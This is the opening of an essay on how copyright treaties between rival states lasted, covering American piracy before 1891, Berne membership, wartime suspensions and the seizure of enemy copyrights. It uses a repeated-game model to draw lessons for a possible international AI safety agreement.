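# How well copyright treaties have lasted between rival powers, and what that suggests for an international AI safety agreement

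## What a copyright treaty requires, and how to judge whether it lasts

Copyright is an author's legal right to control who copies, translates, performs or broadcasts a work. Each state grants the right under its own law and only on its own territory, so states that want their authors paid abroad have to negotiate copyright treaties. The oldest general copyright treaty dates from 1886. The United States joined it only in 1989, China in 1992, and Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

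Three treaties account for most of the history. The Berne Convention of 1886 requires members to protect each other's authors as they protect their own and to meet a common minimum standard. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, now administers it. Members last revised it in Paris in 1971, and it had 176 parties by June 2018, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *International Copyright Relations of the United States*. The Universal Copyright Convention (UCC), adopted in 1952 under UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, set lower requirements so that countries such as the United States could keep fixed terms and compulsory copyright notices. It connected Berne's members with countries outside Berne, and it lost most of its importance once nearly every trading nation had adopted Berne's rules. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual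 Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to follow almost all of Berne's substantive rules. A state that loses a dispute and does not comply can face trade penalties.

Proposals to limit dangerous AI development depend on rival states keeping their word, which is why people now ask how well copyright treaties have lasted. Rivals have made copyright promises to each other for more than a century, keeping some and breaking others.

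### Why free copying pays some countries

The U.S. Copyright Office says that no "international copyright" protects a work throughout the world. Whether a writer can stop a copier in a given country depends on that country's law. A few states have protected foreign authors voluntarily, as France did by decree in 1852 in the hope that others would do the same, but a state without a treaty has no duty to do so.

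Copying can make books very cheap. An American could buy Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* for six cents in 1843, while the English price was $2.50, according to *Copying and Copyright* (Varian 2005). Part of the gap is probably because the American edition was a pamphlet or newspaper and the English one was a bound book. Still, American readers got Dickens for very little, and people in London bore the loss.

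A country that buys more books from abroad than it sells there, a net importer, therefore has a reason to stay out of any treaty. Scotchmer (2002), in *The Political Economy of Intellectual Property Treaties*, works out how strong that reason is for inventions, and the reasoning carries over to books. If a country deciding by itself doesn't protect foreign works, its readers get all of them at a competitive price. If it does, they pay a monopoly price, which leaves them only a fraction m of the earlier benefit from each work, but foreigners produce more works because they earn more. The country gains only if the number of foreign works grows by a factor of more than 1/m. If m is one half, this one country's protection would have to lead foreign authors to write more than twice as many books. A very large market might have that effect, but a small one won't, so a small country does better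 by copying.

A net exporter is in the opposite position. It earns royalties from abroad, while foreign readers, whom its negotiators do not represent, pay the higher prices. A country can move from one position to the other. According to Varian, the United States had little to lose from piracy in 1837 but a lot to gain from respecting foreign copyright by 1891, above all the rights that Britain would grant in return. Khan (2004), in *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, tested the claim about the earlier period against copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a large publisher's financial records. She concluded that the United States had benefited from piracy, and that its choice of copyright law followed its level of economic development.

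During the TRIPS negotiations, developing countries made the importer's case again, arguing that they would pay the higher prices while the extra innovation took place in the North, according to a working paper by Palmedo (2015). But copying doesn't benefit everyone in an importing country. Local authors have to compete with foreign books on which nobody has paid a royalty. Varian counts American authors and publishers among those who pushed for copyright for foreign works, partly to end competition from cheap editions of Dickens.

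### An English novel in New York

In 1880, a New York printer could reprint and sell a London novelist's book without asking her, because American law gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Golan v. Holder* (2012) recounts. A publisher might pay her for an early copy to get a few days' lead over other reprinters, but she had no legal right to payment.

Now suppose another London novelist publishes in 2026. The United States must give her the same protection it gives an American novelist, even where English law differs. This rule is called national treatment. American copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so her copyright there does too.

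National treatment alone doesn't help a foreign author much in a country that gives its own writers little protection. If American novelists had copyright for only five years, a foreign novelist would also have only five years in the United States. Treaties therefore add minimum standards, which foreigners can claim even where local writers get less. The Berne Convention generally requires copyright to last for at least the author's life plus 50 years. It also requires exclusive rights over reproduction, translation, adaptation, public performance and broadcasting, subject to some exceptions.

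Formalities are administrative steps that a state makes a condition of copyright. The United States long required authors to print a notice in each copy, register the work and later renew the registration, and an author who missed a step could lose the copyright. Berne members may not impose such conditions on each other's authors, but they may still impose them on their own. The United States still requires an American to register a work before suing over it, while a novelist in London can sue there without registering.

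The last idea, reciprocity, applied mostly in the years between the two novels. From 1891 through most of the twentieth century, a foreign author could get American copyright only if her country gave rights to Americans and she had the book printed in the United States. Early treaties between pairs of European states also required strict reciprocity, and *Berne-ing the Soviet Copyright Codes* (Goldman, 1990) blames this requirement for their failure to stop piracy. Under Berne, the exchange happens when a state joins. It must then protect authors from every other member, and the other members must protect its authors, with no need to compare their laws.

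Parts of the text still reflect the older bargaining. Article 6 of *The Berne Convention* (1971) lets members restrict the rights of authors from an outside country that fails to protect members' works adequately. Article 7 lets a member with a long copyright term limit a foreign work's protection to the term in the work's country of origin. The United States does not generally use that option.

Reciprocity gives a country that mainly imports copyrighted works a reason to protect foreign authors. If other countries protect its authors anyway, a small country gains nothing by protecting theirs, and it can copy foreign works while collecting royalties abroad. But if they protect only members' authors, it must join to give its own authors protected access to large foreign markets. Scotchmer shows that even small countries may then join. Some still won't because they have too few authors who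 could sell abroad, and they need another inducement, such as better access to foreign markets for their goods.

### Breaking a treaty, and judging one

A government that has promised to protect the London novelist can go back on that promise in three ways. Non-compliance means remaining a member but failing to protect her. Suspension means announcing that it will not honour British copyrights for the length of a war, or as a penalty, while its obligations to everyone else stand. Withdrawal means giving formal notice and leaving. Any of the three is a defection when it leaves the other side worse off. The government is in breach when its law gives her no protection, or protection she has no practical way to use, but not merely because a pirate sells her book on a street corner.

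How durable a treaty is depends on what one measures. The simplest test is whether states join and stay. The Berne Convention does very well on this test. It has grown from nine founding members to 176 parties, and Goldman thought that few international agreements had matched its permanence or stability.

A second test is whether a treaty's rules have become stronger or weaker over time, since states can keep a treaty in force by loosening it until it binds nobody. Berne's members have mostly extended and refined their rules, but the 1971 Paris text also contains an appendix for developing countries. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, the appendix lets these countries license translations and reproductions for educational purposes without the author's consent, in return for payment. This could be seen as weakening the treaty or as a concession to keep poorer members.

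Observance, meaning what happens from day to day in legislatures, courts and markets, is harder to measure, and good figures are rare. Varian cited an industry estimate from the years after TRIPS that 36 percent of the world's personal computer software was pirated, with higher shares in poorer countries, but he warned that illicit activity is notoriously difficult to count. The trade association that produced the estimate also had an interest in a high number.

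The remaining test is enforcement, which covers what a state suffers when it breaks the rules and whether that moves it to comply. The original Berne system was weak on this test. Members could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but they could opt out of that procedure, and the convention set no sanctions. Nobody brought an enforcement action before 1994.

The United States' first years in Berne show why the tests should be applied separately. Article 18 requires a new member to protect existing foreign works unless their copyright term has run out. Many such works had never had American protection, or had lost it over a formality, and Congress left them free to copy when the United States joined in 1989. Mexico complained, and Thailand and Russia were reluctant to protect older American works until the United States did the same for theirs. The U.S. Supreme Court later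 found that Berne's lack of a serious dispute process had left Congress free to avoid the article. TRIPS then brought the prospect of WTO penalties, and in 1994 Congress restored the missing copyrights. So between 1989 and 1994 Berne gained a major member and kept its rules intact, while that member openly disregarded one of them and faced no formal penalty.

### Why rivals might keep the bargain

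A state in a copyright treaty could, in principle, copy the other side's books while still collecting royalties on its own books. The usual explanation for why it might not comes from the theory of repeated games, which studies players who face the same choice over and over.

Suppose two rivals each protect the other's works. In any year when both comply, each gets a payoff of R. If one cheats while the other still complies, the cheater gets T, which is larger than R. Once the victim also stops complying, each gets P, which is smaller than R. The weight each side puts on next year compared with this one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, a benefit next year counts for 70 percent of the same benefit now. A government that expects to lose office, or expects a war to end the arrangement anyway, has a low δ.

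Suppose a year of cheating ends the bargain for good. Complying for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Cheating is worth T this year and P in every year after it, or T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what a state gains from cheating in the year it cheats. The denominator is the difference between what it gets in that year and what it gets each year after the treaty breaks down. If T=5, R=3 and P=1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. A state with δ=0.7 is above this threshold, so complying is worth more to it (10 in total) than cheating (about 7.3).

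Now let the cheating go unseen for k years. The cheat collects T in each of them before the breakdown begins, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The states' interests have not changed, but the left-hand side shrinks with every year of delay. At k=1 it is 0.7 and the bargain holds. At k=2 it is 0.49, which is just too low. At k=3 it is 0.343, and the bargain fails by a wide margin because cheating is worth about 12.1 and complying is worth 10. For the bargain to hold with a three-year delay, both sides would need a δ of about 0.79.

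The formula also covers a country that imports books but has almost none to sell abroad. Such a country may do worse by protecting foreign books than it would if everybody copied, which puts R below P. If R is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the fraction is 1.125, and no δ can be that high, however patient the government. The threat that others will copy its authors' books does not deter it, because it has hardly any authors whom foreigners want to read. The treaty then needs a benefit from another field, which raises R, or a penalty from another field, which lowers P. TRIPS did this by tying copyright to trade. Scotchmer writes that the link allowed negotiators to strong-arm small countries into treaties against their interest.

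The model is crude. It assumes that the payoffs stay the same each year, which would be false in a contest where one side could gain an irreversible lead. It also assumes that delay comes only from the time needed to detect a violation, but a slow response increases k too. In the Article 18 affair, Congress had put its position in a public statute, so there was nothing to detect, yet the violation lasted about six years because the other members had no quick way to respond.

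It is disputed whether the United States came out ahead in those years. Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Golan*, thought the country had enjoyed Berne's benefits all along. The majority replied that friction with other countries had given Congress reason to doubt that American authors were getting the full benefits of membership, and so, in effect, that T was lower than it looked.

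## The United States outside the Berne Convention, 1790–1914

The first federal copyright act, passed in 1790, closely followed Britain's Statute of Anne, according to the commentary in Primary Sources of Copyright, an online archive. Section 5 of the act expressly excluded foreign authors, and Spoo (2017), in *Courtesy Paratexts*, shows that Congress kept the exclusion when it rewrote the law in 1831 and 1870.

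Americans bought a great many British books. The country was a net importer of fiction, and the 1850 census put literacy among white adults at about 90 percent. According to American Heritage's *Copy Wrong*, publishers competed to bribe English pressmen for early sheets of new books, rushed them across the Atlantic and had cheap editions out within hours. Spoo records that hundreds of thousands of pirated copies of Dickens's works circulated in the country from the 1830s on, and Dickens complained in 1842 that American booksellers were growing rich on books whose authors received nothing. American law also subsidised typesetters, printers, binders and readers, according to Reason's *How Writers Coped Without Copyright*, a review of Spoo's earlier book on the period.

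British authors kept writing anyway, because copyright at home still earned them a living. Americans could therefore copy their books with little risk that fewer new ones would be written. In Scotchmer's analysis, copying is an importing country's best choice in this situation.

Khan's conclusion that the country as a whole gained rests on 2,658 book prices and 1,500 profit margins from 1832 to 1858, and on records of 1,367 literary authors from 1790 to 1920. The author records let her compare the periods before and after the reform of 1891. American authors complained that cheap foreign books were undercutting theirs, but her regressions do not support this. She also found no evidence that the lack of international copyright discouraged Americans from writing for a living, although the effect of the 1891 reform differed between kinds of book. The lack of international copyright did not reduce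 publishers' profits either.

The price and margin data stop in 1858, before the flood of very cheap reprints in the 1870s and 1880s that American authors and publishers complained of most. The financial accounts also come from a single large publisher. The large houses had no legal copyright in their British authors' work, but they had a private substitute, which may be why they managed so well.

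### Trade courtesy

When a New York firm paid for an English novel and advertised it, a Philadelphia firm could be selling the same text a few days later, sometimes a few hours later. The larger publishers responded by agreeing not to reprint each other's foreign titles, an arrangement they called the courtesy of the trade. Safner (2023), in *Honor among thieves*, calls the resulting claims pseudo-property rights, and they worked much like copyright.

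At first a firm claimed a book by announcing that it meant to publish it. Too many firms announced too many books, so the rule became stricter, and a firm had to buy advance sheets from the English side or reach an agreement with the author. A firm that had paid to publish an author could then expect first refusal of that author's next book. Firms could sell their claims to one another. Any firm could still publish long-dead and classic authors.

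Some of the payments were large. The Harper firm of New York gave Dickens £1,000 for the magazine rights to *A Tale of Two Cities* (about $113,000 in 2014 money) and £1,250 for *Great Expectations*. But one publisher estimated in 1876 that advance sheets usually fetched between £25 and £100. Scholars disagree about how well foreign authors did overall, and Spoo presents both positions without choosing. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice who dissented in *Golan*, argued as a law professor in 1970 that many English writers earned more from American advance sheets than from royalties at home. The economist Stan Liebowitz replied in 2016 that British authors got either nothing or less than copyright would have brought them.

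Courts would not enforce courtesy claims. A federal court held in 1865 that such a claim was not property in any sense known to the law. Publishers therefore enforced the claims themselves, usually beginning with a polite letter. When the Harpers announced a book by the French critic Hippolyte Taine in 1870, Henry Holt, who had already published several of Taine's books, wrote to ask whether that didn't entitle him to this one, and the Harpers withdrew. If letters failed, a firm could shame the offender in public or cut its own prices. After John W. Lovell reprinted the poems of Jean Ingelow, Roberts Brothers of Boston advertised to booksellers throughout the country in 1880, asking them not to stock his edition, and cut its own prices by as much as half. After T.L. McElrath reprinted *Hard Times* in 1854, the Harpers sold the novel at half his price, and his firm is supposed to have failed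 as a result.

A publisher's last resort against a rival who broke trade courtesy was to reprint that rival's foreign authors. In 1870 the Harpers punished Fields, Osgood & Co. of Boston by bringing out an edition of Tennyson, whom that firm and its predecessors had published for almost thirty years. This led other publishers to rush out their own editions, which was the kind of competition courtesy existed to prevent. The Boston firm never fully regained its hold on its most valuable poet.

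About ten major firms kept the rule in the 1870s, but a new kind of publisher was emerging that printed foreign novels on cheap paper, seldom paid the author, and relied on the first publisher's advertising to sell them. The usual sanctions had little effect on these newcomers, which had no foreign authors for the Harpers to poach, no standing in the trade to lose, and prices already about as low as they could go. Like a country that imports books and has no authors to sell abroad, they gained more from unrestricted copying than from mutual restraint.

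The newcomers also had a case against courtesy, under which they were expected to respect every claim the old houses had already made and got nothing in return. George Munro, whose Seaside Library sold inexpensive reprints, boasted in 1884 that the cheap libraries had broken down a wall of privilege. He said the old houses used their agreement to dictate low terms to foreign authors. This was at least plausible, since an author whose publisher had a courtesy claim could not easily get a second bid. Even the Harpers had conceded in 1877 that when publishers fought over a title, "the reading public devours it".

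By the 1880s cheap editions had made a losing business of trade courtesy, the pact among publishers not to compete for authors. Holt had paid Thomas Hardy a 10 percent royalty on many of his novels until piracy made them unprofitable. Appleton could no longer easily afford the $1,000 a novel it had been paying the Welsh writer Rhoda Broughton. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act against combinations in restraint of trade, and the pact began to look like a legal risk too.

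### From bilateral treaties to Berne

European publishers also routinely copied foreign works. Stephens (2022) notes in *Copyright's International Conventions* that Belgian printers copied French books, French publishers copied British ones, and some British publishers reprinted Americans such as Poe. European governments tried to stop this with bilateral treaties, but each treaty had its own terms, and a pirate could move to a country that had not yet signed one with the author's government.

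France's decree of 1852 started a discussion of a uniform copyright rule, and in 1858 governments, authors, librarians, booksellers and printers met at a congress in Brussels but settled nothing. The novelist Victor Hugo campaigned for an agreement in the following decades, and the Swiss government hosted diplomatic conferences at Berne from 1884 to 1886. On 9 September 1886 ten states signed: Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia. Liberia did not ratify, which left nine founding members.

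The United States sent only an observer. The obstacle in 1886 was national treatment, which would have obliged it to give British novelists the same copyright as Americans, wherever their books were printed. At the time it gave them none, and Congress had been refusing much weaker protection for fifty years. Stephens attributes the country's long absence to the clash between Berne and American law, which required registration and a copyright notice, gave authors a shorter term and did not recognise moral rights, such as an author's right to object to a mutilated edition. This is a good explanation for the twentieth century, but it fits 1886 poorly because the original convention let the country of origin impose formalities such as registration. Members abolished formalities only in 1908, added moral rights in 1928, and made a term of life plus 50 years compulsory in 1948.

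### The Chace Act of 1891

Senator Henry Clay introduced the first bill to recognise British copyrights in 1837, after British authors petitioned Congress. It would have protected only books that an American printer manufactured within a month of publication abroad. The American book trade still opposed it, and it never became law. President Franklin Pierce signed a copyright treaty with Britain in 1854, but it failed in the Senate after publishers and booksellers fought it. Petitioners, including Longfellow and Harriet Beecher Stowe, appealed to Congress more than a hundred times up to 1875.

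American authors had wanted international copyright all along, but the established publishers changed sides. The Harpers had pirated at least two of Dickens's early books, but by 1884 they were arguing for international copyright, provided that protected books were printed in the United States. They said that without this condition readers might have trouble getting books from a source as remote as London. They also had a financial reason to support copyright, because too many people were legally copying English books. Publishers later stated this reason openly to the federal Commissioner of Labor. Charles Scribner's Sons told him that making a profit on reprints of recent English books had become almost impossible without protection.

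The typesetters' unions mattered just as much. While British novels had no copyright in the United States, Americans set the type for every American edition. An unconditional copyright might have let a London publisher print for both markets at home and ship copies to the United States. The unions came to support the bill when it guaranteed the typesetting to American shops, and it passed in March 1891 as the International Copyright Act, known as the Chace Act after Senator Jonathan Chace.

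Even some pirates had begun to change their practices. Roberts Brothers had denounced Lovell over Ingelow's poems in 1880, but in 1890 Lovell published one of her stories with the words "Authorized Edition" on it.

The Chace Act of 1891 let foreign authors obtain American copyright on two conditions. First, the author's country had to give Americans comparable rights, which the president certified by proclamation. Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland qualified on 1 July 1891, and Germany and Italy the next year. Second, the book had to be printed from type set in the United States, or from plates made from that type. In practice, the author also had to publish there no later than at home. A famous novelist with a New York publisher could do this, but a beginner who needed a success in London before any American firm would take her book had usually lost her American rights by then. In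 1909 Congress required printing and binding to take place in the United States as well, but exempted foreign books in foreign languages. The burden therefore fell mainly on foreigners writing in English, whose books Americans were most likely to read.

The act's effect on prices is unclear. When the Commissioner of Labor surveyed the trade about ten years later, some firms reported little change and others reported higher book prices. Spoo points out that the survey's questions about copyright and piracy did not separate piracy from courtesy, so the firms may have been comparing quite different things.

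### Whether states join once they have works to sell

Khan (2024), in *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America*, gives the best-known explanation of why the United States extended copyright to foreign authors in 1891. She writes that towards the end of the century the country began to produce cultural goods worth protecting, which shifted its interests towards international copyright. If she is right, a country that copies today can be expected to sign a copyright treaty, and to comply with it, once its own authors have a market abroad.

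Khan's figures on best-sellers fit this. Two thirds of best-selling fiction authors in the United States were foreign between 1790 and 1829, but by the early twentieth century most best-selling authors there were American. She acknowledges that the new law may have caused part of the change.

The timing is harder to explain. Rapone (2023), in *The Production of Knowledge and Culture*, counted American books from the title pages deposited for copyright registration and found that output per head began to climb around 1830. Khan also dates the rise of American novelists to after the 1830s. Neither measures foreign demand, and an increase in American schoolbooks would not give anyone a reason to want a treaty with Britain. Still, the British were reprinting American authors by the 1840s, and the United States took another fifty years to act.

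Other countries also fit poorly with the rule that countries joined once they had books to export. Haiti, Liberia and Tunisia signed in 1886 with almost nothing to export, though Tunisia was a French protectorate and Paris presumably decided for it. Russia is a more telling exception. Tolstoy was widely read across Europe by the 1890s, and Russians debated joining, but their publishers and booksellers wanted to keep translating foreign books without paying. Goldman records that they won the debate, and Russia stayed out.

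The United States became the world's largest exporter of films, music and books in the twentieth century, yet it did not join Berne until 1989. This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the claim that countries join copyright treaties once they have works to export. Having works to sell creates a domestic group that wants a treaty, but whether that group prevails depends on who stands to lose. In 1891 the exporters won because two other groups joined them: publishers who no longer profited from copying, and printers whose support Congress had gained with the manufacturing clause. The repeated-game model treats a state as one player with one set of payoffs, but in the American case different groups had different payoffs, and the law changed when enough of them had been compensated or could no longer profit from copying.

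This is a slow and unreliable way for a rival to change its position. It also had a lasting effect on the terms, because the printers defended the manufacturing clause for decades after they won it.

### Berne protection without membership

The United States could stay outside partly because its publishers found a way to get Berne's benefits without joining. Americans had used the same method before the convention existed. British law protected foreigners who published first in the United Kingdom while they were anywhere in the British dominions, and a visit to Canada met the residence requirement. The Grolier Club's *Clemens and Copyright* describes how Mark Twain had a Montreal firm issue *The Prince and the Pauper* in 1881, in an edition the firm labelled a "Copyright Edition", to forestall pirates.

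Berne made the method far more valuable because it based protection on the place of publication as well as the author's nationality. An American who first published in a member country received a native author's rights there and the convention's rights in every other member. Publishing in New York and London at the same time was enough, because the convention then treated Britain as the book's country of origin. The 1948 text of *The Berne Convention* counts two editions as simultaneous if they appear within thirty days of each other. Through what publishers came to call the back door to Berne, an American publisher could get a book protected in France, Germany and the other member countries by putting copies on sale in London or Toronto at about the time it came out at home.

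American publishers could typeset a book once, at home, and hold copyright across the Berne Union, but Canadian authors who wanted American copyright had to have their books typeset in the United States. They then had little reason to have them typeset again in Canada, so Canadian printers lost the work, and Britain complained on Canada's behalf.

Berne's members responded with an Additional Protocol, signed on 20 March 1914, which allowed any member whose authors did not get adequate protection in an outside country to restrict the rights of that country's authors in return. The restrictions could not apply to authors who actually lived in a member country, or to rights in books already published. A member imposing them had to notify the Swiss government in writing, naming the country and the restrictions, and the Swiss would inform the other members. The 1948 text, which carries these rules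 in Article 6, adds that if the country of first publication restricts a book, no other member has to give it more protection than that country does. If Canada restricted an American novel first published there, every other member could therefore limit its protection to the same level.

Before the 1914 protocol, a country outside the Berne Union could gain protection for its authors in member countries without any risk of losing it. The protocol let members lower T, the payoff in the game from taking protection without giving it. Members could retaliate but did not have to, and each decided for itself whether a copyright that depended on American typesetting was "adequate". A member that retaliated also risked having Washington withdraw the proclamation that protected its own authors in the United States, Britain's largest foreign market for books in English.

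The threat did not persuade Congress to drop the manufacturing clause. Congress exempted more and more foreign books from it, but the clause remained in force until 1986, and American publishers kept using the Canadian route until the United States joined Berne in 1989.

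## Copyright between enemies in the two world wars, 1914–1945

The Additional Protocol of March 1914 let members of the Berne Union retaliate against countries outside it. It took effect on 20 April 1915, according to BIRPI, the union's later secretariat. By then Germany had been at war with Britain, France and Belgium for eight months. All four were founding members, and it was unclear whether they still had to protect each other's authors.

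In January 1915 the Börsenverein, the German book trade's association, asked the Leipzig chamber of commerce whether the convention still applied. The chamber consulted the Foreign Office in Berlin and replied in March that legal theorists disagreed and that nobody knew what the enemy states would do. Governments had no experience of what war did to a treaty with many members, according to *Geistiges Eigentum in Kriegszeiten* (Lohr 2006), a study of Berne in both wars.

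### No member withdrew

A treaty between two states lapsed when they went to war, but the Berne Convention had eighteen members in 1914, and some were neutral. Continental lawyers argued that a state could not stop applying the convention to some members while keeping it for the rest. In their view, unless the state left or a majority dissolved the union, it had to go on protecting enemy authors.

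The British government's lawyers took the opposite view. In April 1916 Smith and Cave (1916), in *Copyright Conventions and Treaties*, advised the Foreign Office that war had suspended the copyright conventions between the countries fighting it. They thought, with some doubt, that books published in Germany during the war were not protected in Britain, so a British firm could translate and sell them without asking the author.

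No state withdrew from the Berne Convention in either war. The Verdragenbank's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register, shows that Germany, Italy, Japan, Hungary, Britain, France and Canada all became parties to the 1928 version between 1931 and 1933, and that none of them renounced it. The only renunciation on the list is Indonesia's, in 1959. Germany also went on acting as a member after its defeat in 1918. Le Droit d'Auteur (1920), the journal of the union's office in Berne, lists an official German notice of December 1919 announcing that Sweden had ratified the convention. Germany issued the notice before the peace treaty that was supposed to restore its copyright relations had taken effect.

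However, a register records only formal steps. It also gives no end date for Latvia, although the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940 and its government after that did not recognise Berne.

The better evidence for wartime observance is that complaints were rare. Lohr found only one judgment from the First World War in any country. A Milan music publisher sued a Hamburg publisher for reprinting two Verdi operas, and in July 1917 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for the Italian firm because rights acquired before the war remained valid. Only two judgments survive from the Second World War, and both upheld the convention: a Berlin court's in July 1942 and the Supreme Court of Canada's in March 1943.

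Lohr gives most of the credit to the Berne office, a small administrative bureau under Swiss supervision. In October 1914 its director, Ernst Röthlisberger, declared that members must follow the convention, which gave publishers a clear rule when their own governments had none. When someone reprinted an enemy's book, the office and the publishers' associations printed notices and called for a boycott, much as the Harpers and their friends had once enforced trade courtesy. In September 1916 the Börsenverein's board rejected any reprisals against enemy copyrights.

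Lower demand, as well as restraint, probably limited how much publishers pirated enemy works. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) reports that the German-language share of operas in the United States fell from 50 to 7 percent at the start of the First World War.

A similar doubt applies to Lohr's most striking example. In November 1942 German diplomats in Geneva sent Berlin a summary of a *Manchester Guardian* item reporting complaints that Germany, Italy and Japan respected British copyrights far more than Britain's allies did, and that the Soviet Union had never paid a penny for British writing. Lohr points out that the three Axis states belonged to Berne, while the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not. This fits the idea that behaviour followed treaty membership and not alliances. But the evidence is a newspaper item relayed by diplomats who had good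 reason to welcome it. A government that doesn't want its people reading British novels also loses little by not printing them.

### What Britain suspended and Versailles restored

Britain acted on its lawyers' view in August 1916 with a law that gave a public trustee the British copyrights in works that enemies wrote or first published during the war. The government said that these works might otherwise lose all protection. It limited the measure to the war and promised to compensate the owners afterwards. Lawyers, publishers' associations and the Berne office still condemned it as a breach of the convention.

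The peace treaty signed at Versailles in June 1919 followed the British view that the war had interrupted copyright. Article 306, reproduced in the US State Department's *Section VII.—Industrial property (Art. 306 to 311)*, "re-established or restored" literary and artistic rights from the day the treaty took effect, including rights that authors would have acquired if there had been no war. But everything the Allies had done to German copyrights stayed valid, and Germans could not claim for any use that Allied governments had made or allowed. The Allies could also restrict German rights in future in exchange for a reasonable royalty, for reasons that included making Germany carry out the rest of the treaty. The German delegation asked for the same treatment in return, and the Allies refused.

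Article 309 treated the two sides more equally. It barred private suits by either side over wartime copying and gave publishers a year from the signing to sell what they had printed. The American delegate objected that this took property from Americans without compensation, so the article did not apply between the United States and Germany.

Lawyers and publishers on both sides were indignant at a treaty that restored something they believed had never lapsed. Another article cancelled pre-war licences between the former enemies and gave licensees six months to ask for new ones. The Börsenverein agreed with the Berne office to ignore the deadline. Authors and publishers in the Allied countries also rejected the rules, which according to Lohr played no part in the book trade between the wars. Britain changed its approach in September 1939, when its new wartime law expressly recognised national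 treatment.

### Enemy copyrights in the United States

The United States did not belong to the Berne Convention during either war, so nothing it did to German copyrights could violate the convention. German authors held their American copyrights under a presidential proclamation of 1892.

Stephenson (1944), in *Copyright in a World at War*, explains how the Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 treated authors living in enemy countries. They could still register new books in Washington, but they could not sue anyone who copied the books until the war was over. The president could license an American to publish such a book if that served the public welfare. The licensee paid up to 5 percent of the value of the use to the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy property, who put the money in a trust fund. The author had a year after the war to sue for a reasonable royalty.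 German authors who had settled in the United States kept all their rights, including the right to sue.

On those terms the act only postponed an enemy's rights, but another section let the Custodian seize and sell a copyright, which permanently ended the owner's rights. Stephenson, a young Kentucky lawyer, thought the Custodian was unlikely to do this to a book or a piece of music.

By the time she published this in May 1944, the Custodian had already seized more than 72,000 copyrights, though he was licensing rather than selling them. He could seize them because Congress had widened the law in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government could now take title to any foreigner's property, enemy or not, and use it for the benefit of the United States. President Roosevelt set up a new Office of Alien Property Custodian in March 1942 and gave it authority over foreign copyrights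 that July. The Office also took over enemy property from the First World War that the government had not returned.

The Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual report for the period March 11, 1942 to June 30, 1943* counts 72,119 copyrights seized by the end of that period. Only 1,763 of them had belonged to German owners. Almost all the rest were for music, and they came in nearly equal numbers from publishers in Italy and occupied France. The Custodian explained that enemy and occupied countries had too many copyrights for him to take them all, so he took scientific and technical works that the war effort needed and works whose royalties were large enough to be worth collecting. One reason to take French royalties was that money sent to occupied Paris could have ended up in German hands. Biasi and Moser write that the Custodian had seized all enemy-owned copyrights by 1944, which is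 hard to reconcile with his account of a selective policy.

The US proclamations protecting German and Italian authors were still in force in 1944, as was a copyright treaty with Japan. Germany therefore still had full copyright relations with the United States, but a Leipzig publisher could have no rights to its own books there, no access to the courts and no royalties.

### Reprinting German science

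American scientists depended on German books. When the war began, the United States was spending $1.5 million a year on foreign books and journals, most of them by German scientists. Libraries kept buying German works through agents in neutral countries until the State Department banned payments to Germany. Librarians and scientists then pressed the Custodian to seize the copyrights, so that Americans could have the books without paying the Nazi state.

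The Book Republication Program began in 1942. A committee drawn from learned societies, libraries and federal agencies helped the Custodian choose titles, and 36 American publishers bid for licences to print exact copies in German, which most scientists could still read. Publishers also influenced the choice, and J.W. Edwards, which licensed 650 titles, left it to an editor who had worked in a university library. Each licence lasted six months and could not be extended, so a publisher that charged too much risked losing the next edition to a competitor. The list included Friedrich Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry and *Methoden der mathematischen Physik* by Richard Courant and David Hilbert.

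The publishers paid royalties to the US government, and the Custodian kept these low enough to hold down the cost of the reprints. According to the Edwards company's history, its payments were for the benefit of the original owners.

Prices fell by 25 percent on average. Beilstein's handbook went from $2,000 to $400 a set, and Edwards sold more than 600 sets. In the final version of their study, published in 2021, Biasi and Moser examined how cheaper books affected science. They counted how often later publications cited the reprinted chemistry and mathematics books, and compared citations in English, whose authors were likely to benefit from the American reprints, with citations in other languages. Citations in English could have risen anyway as American science grew after the war, so they made the same comparison for Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights the Custodian could not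 seize because Switzerland was neutral.

According to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), a summary of the published paper, the reprinted books gained 0.202 English-language citations a year relative to both comparison groups. This is only about one more citation per book every five years, but it is a 67 percent increase. The 2018 draft attributes the increase to the reprints' lower prices. By 1956 the reprints had reached both rich and poor American libraries, while the Swiss books were concentrated in two wealthy ones, Yale's and Chicago's.

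The main weakness is that the publishers helped pick the titles. If they chose books that scientists were about to need, citations would have risen even without the reprints. Biasi and Moser therefore compared the reprinted books with Swiss ones that had a similar citation record before 1942, but matching on past citations can't fully account for a good editor's ability to predict demand. They also tested whether the increase came from refugee scientists who brought German work with them, and the result held when they left out the refugees and their students.

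English-language citations did not pull clearly ahead until 1947, and the gap lasted until at least 1970, so most of the measurable benefit of wartime seizure to American science came in peacetime. The study does not estimate what German authors and publishers lost.

Ordinary copyright relations recovered quickly. The US Copyright Office registered 111 foreign-language books published abroad in the year to June 1945 and 3,513 in the following year. Returning the seized copyrights took much longer. The National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, a guide to federal records, mentions a 1946 law for returning property to most classes of foreign owners, but the government still held many copyrights of former enemy nationals in 1962. Congress then returned most of them, except for a few belonging to Nazi leaders. The US Copyright Office's *Copyrights Divested Under Recent Amendments to the Trading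 with the Enemy Act* told owners that their rights would return automatically on 21 January 1963, without compensation or the accumulated royalties. Existing licences stayed valid. The statute, now in the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, describes the return as "a matter of grace", meaning that Congress did not accept that it owed the owners anything.

### Whether war is too extreme a test

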